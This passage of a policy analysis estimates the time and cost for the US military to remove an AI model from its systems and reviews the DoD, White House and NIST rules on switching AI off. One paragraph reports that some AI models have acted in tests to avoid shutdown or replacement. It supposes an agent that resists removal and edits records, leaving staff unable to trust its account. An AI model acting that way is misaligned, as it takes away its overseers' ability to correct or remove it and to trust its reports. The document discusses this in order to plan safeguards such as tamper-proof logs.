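| Level of removal | Systems | Time, 40 at once | Time, all at once | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap to another model | 120 | 11 months | 7 months | $30 million to $400 million |
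| Older methods restored | 120 | 23 to 41 months | 11 to 17 months | $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion |
| Leftover output also suspect | 300 | 56 to 104 months | 14 to 20 months | $0.8 billion to $2.3 billion |

Costs could exceed the top of each range. A few IT projects cost many times their budget, and the military might also have to revive an old system. The 11 critical legacy systems that GAO picked in 2025 cost an average of about $69 million a year each to run, so running one for two extra years could add nearly $140 million.

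### Why removal could be easier than the record suggests

Language models take instructions in ordinary English, so an instruction such as "list every vehicle in this report" works, more or less, with any company's model. ECSS, by contrast, needed 426 documents to specify the interfaces for its first release. Staff replacing a model still have to test the new one's answers, because two models may follow the same instruction differently, but they can begin on the first day instead of writing a new interface.

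The military also replaces models often. Updating Claude had already given the department and its hosting companies practice at part of the swap, whereas nobody had practiced replacing the Individual Master File. The department also has more choice than it did in February 2026, because in May it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A substitute is therefore more likely to be ready, although an agreement with a company does not mean that anyone has tested its model on a particular job.

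An AI can also help with the removal. It could search millions of lines of code for places where a program calls the old model, or explain what an undocumented program does. Both would shorten the inventory, which people had to do largely by hand in the 1990s. If the old AI is suspect, staff should use a model from another company, though that model may have some of the same blind spots.

Approvals may get faster too. On September 28 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone equipment that aims to cut approval times for tested systems to days or weeks. It tells officials to accept tests that another service has already done and to issue temporary approvals when the risk looks manageable, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers only counter-drone systems. If the department did the same for AI and each recertification took two weeks,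 the three rounds in the worked example would take six weeks and the total would fall to six and a half months. Most of that time would go to passing on the orders and compiling the inventory. But quicker approvals would mean weaker evidence that the changed systems worked.

### Why it could be harder

In a memo quoted by AFCEA, Hegseth told the department's staff to imagine how they would have designed their procedures if today's AI had existed at the time, and then to redesign them that way. If they succeed, there will be no earlier method to go back to. A headquarters that has always planned with an AI would have to invent a manual procedure, as the Air Force had to invent common logistics procedures for ECSS.

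The planned network of agents could add connections that nobody has mapped. If one agent sends its results to five others and each of those passes them on, staff would need to trace the whole chain before they could trust the final output. They might also miss some agents, because a worker can connect one without approval, as an Accenture contractor allegedly did, and staff who like their tools may be slow to report them.

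Every estimate so far assumes that the AI does nothing to prevent its removal. In controlled tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. If the agent did this on a military network, staff would face much the same problem as they do with an intruder. They could not rely on its account of what it had done, and might not be able to rely on any record it could edit. The formula would then cover only the work that staff knew about, and officials could finish that work without being sure that the agent was gone.

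A military can reduce this risk before it has any reason to distrust the AI. It can keep logs that the AI cannot change, limit which accounts the AI can create, and regularly practice working without it. This practice would also maintain the skills staff need to go back to older methods.

### What existing rules require

The Defense Department adopted five principles for AI in February 2020 (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). One is that AI must be "governable," which the department defines as designed so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in ways they did not intend. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, repeated the principle in a memorandum the next year, according to Wash100's *DOD Releases Memorandum on Responsible AI; Kathleen Hicks Quoted*.

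The principle is the clearest existing statement that the military must be able to switch an AI off, but it doesn't require the military to be able to do the AI's work afterward. An agent with a working off switch would meet that part of the definition even if nobody remembered how to order fuel pumps without it. It is also unclear how much weight the principle still has, because the January 2026 strategy moved away from the department's earlier emphasis on "responsible AI."

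The main rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it generally would not cover an AI that orders supplies or ranks reports. It might not cover one that plans air strikes either, unless that AI counted as part of a weapon system.

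In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgment, and asked how the department would reduce those risks.

The order was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in defense and intelligence agencies. It requires AI to be "controllable," meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed." Corrective action could include switching the system off, but the definition is less explicit than the 2020 principle.

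The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI that the military depends on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, which was Michael's worry about Claude. It also means the government can't count on the supplier to shut down a faulty AI remotely, so its own staff must know how to shut it down.

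The memorandum also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. They may grant exceptions for essential work, but none can last more than a year. In the worked example, removing an AI and restoring older methods takes at least 23 months if staff recertify 40 systems at a time. An agency that waited until its exception began to start this work would still be relying on the company's AI when the exception expired. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew an exception.

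Outside the military, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets U.S. technical standards, published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It calls on organizations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organization less trustworthy, and to assign people to override or deactivate an AI whose results don't match its intended use. The framework comes closer to what a removal needs because it covers phasing a system out as well as shutting it off. But it is voluntary, and neither it nor the presidential memorandum sets a time limit for a shutdown or requires anyone to rehearse one.
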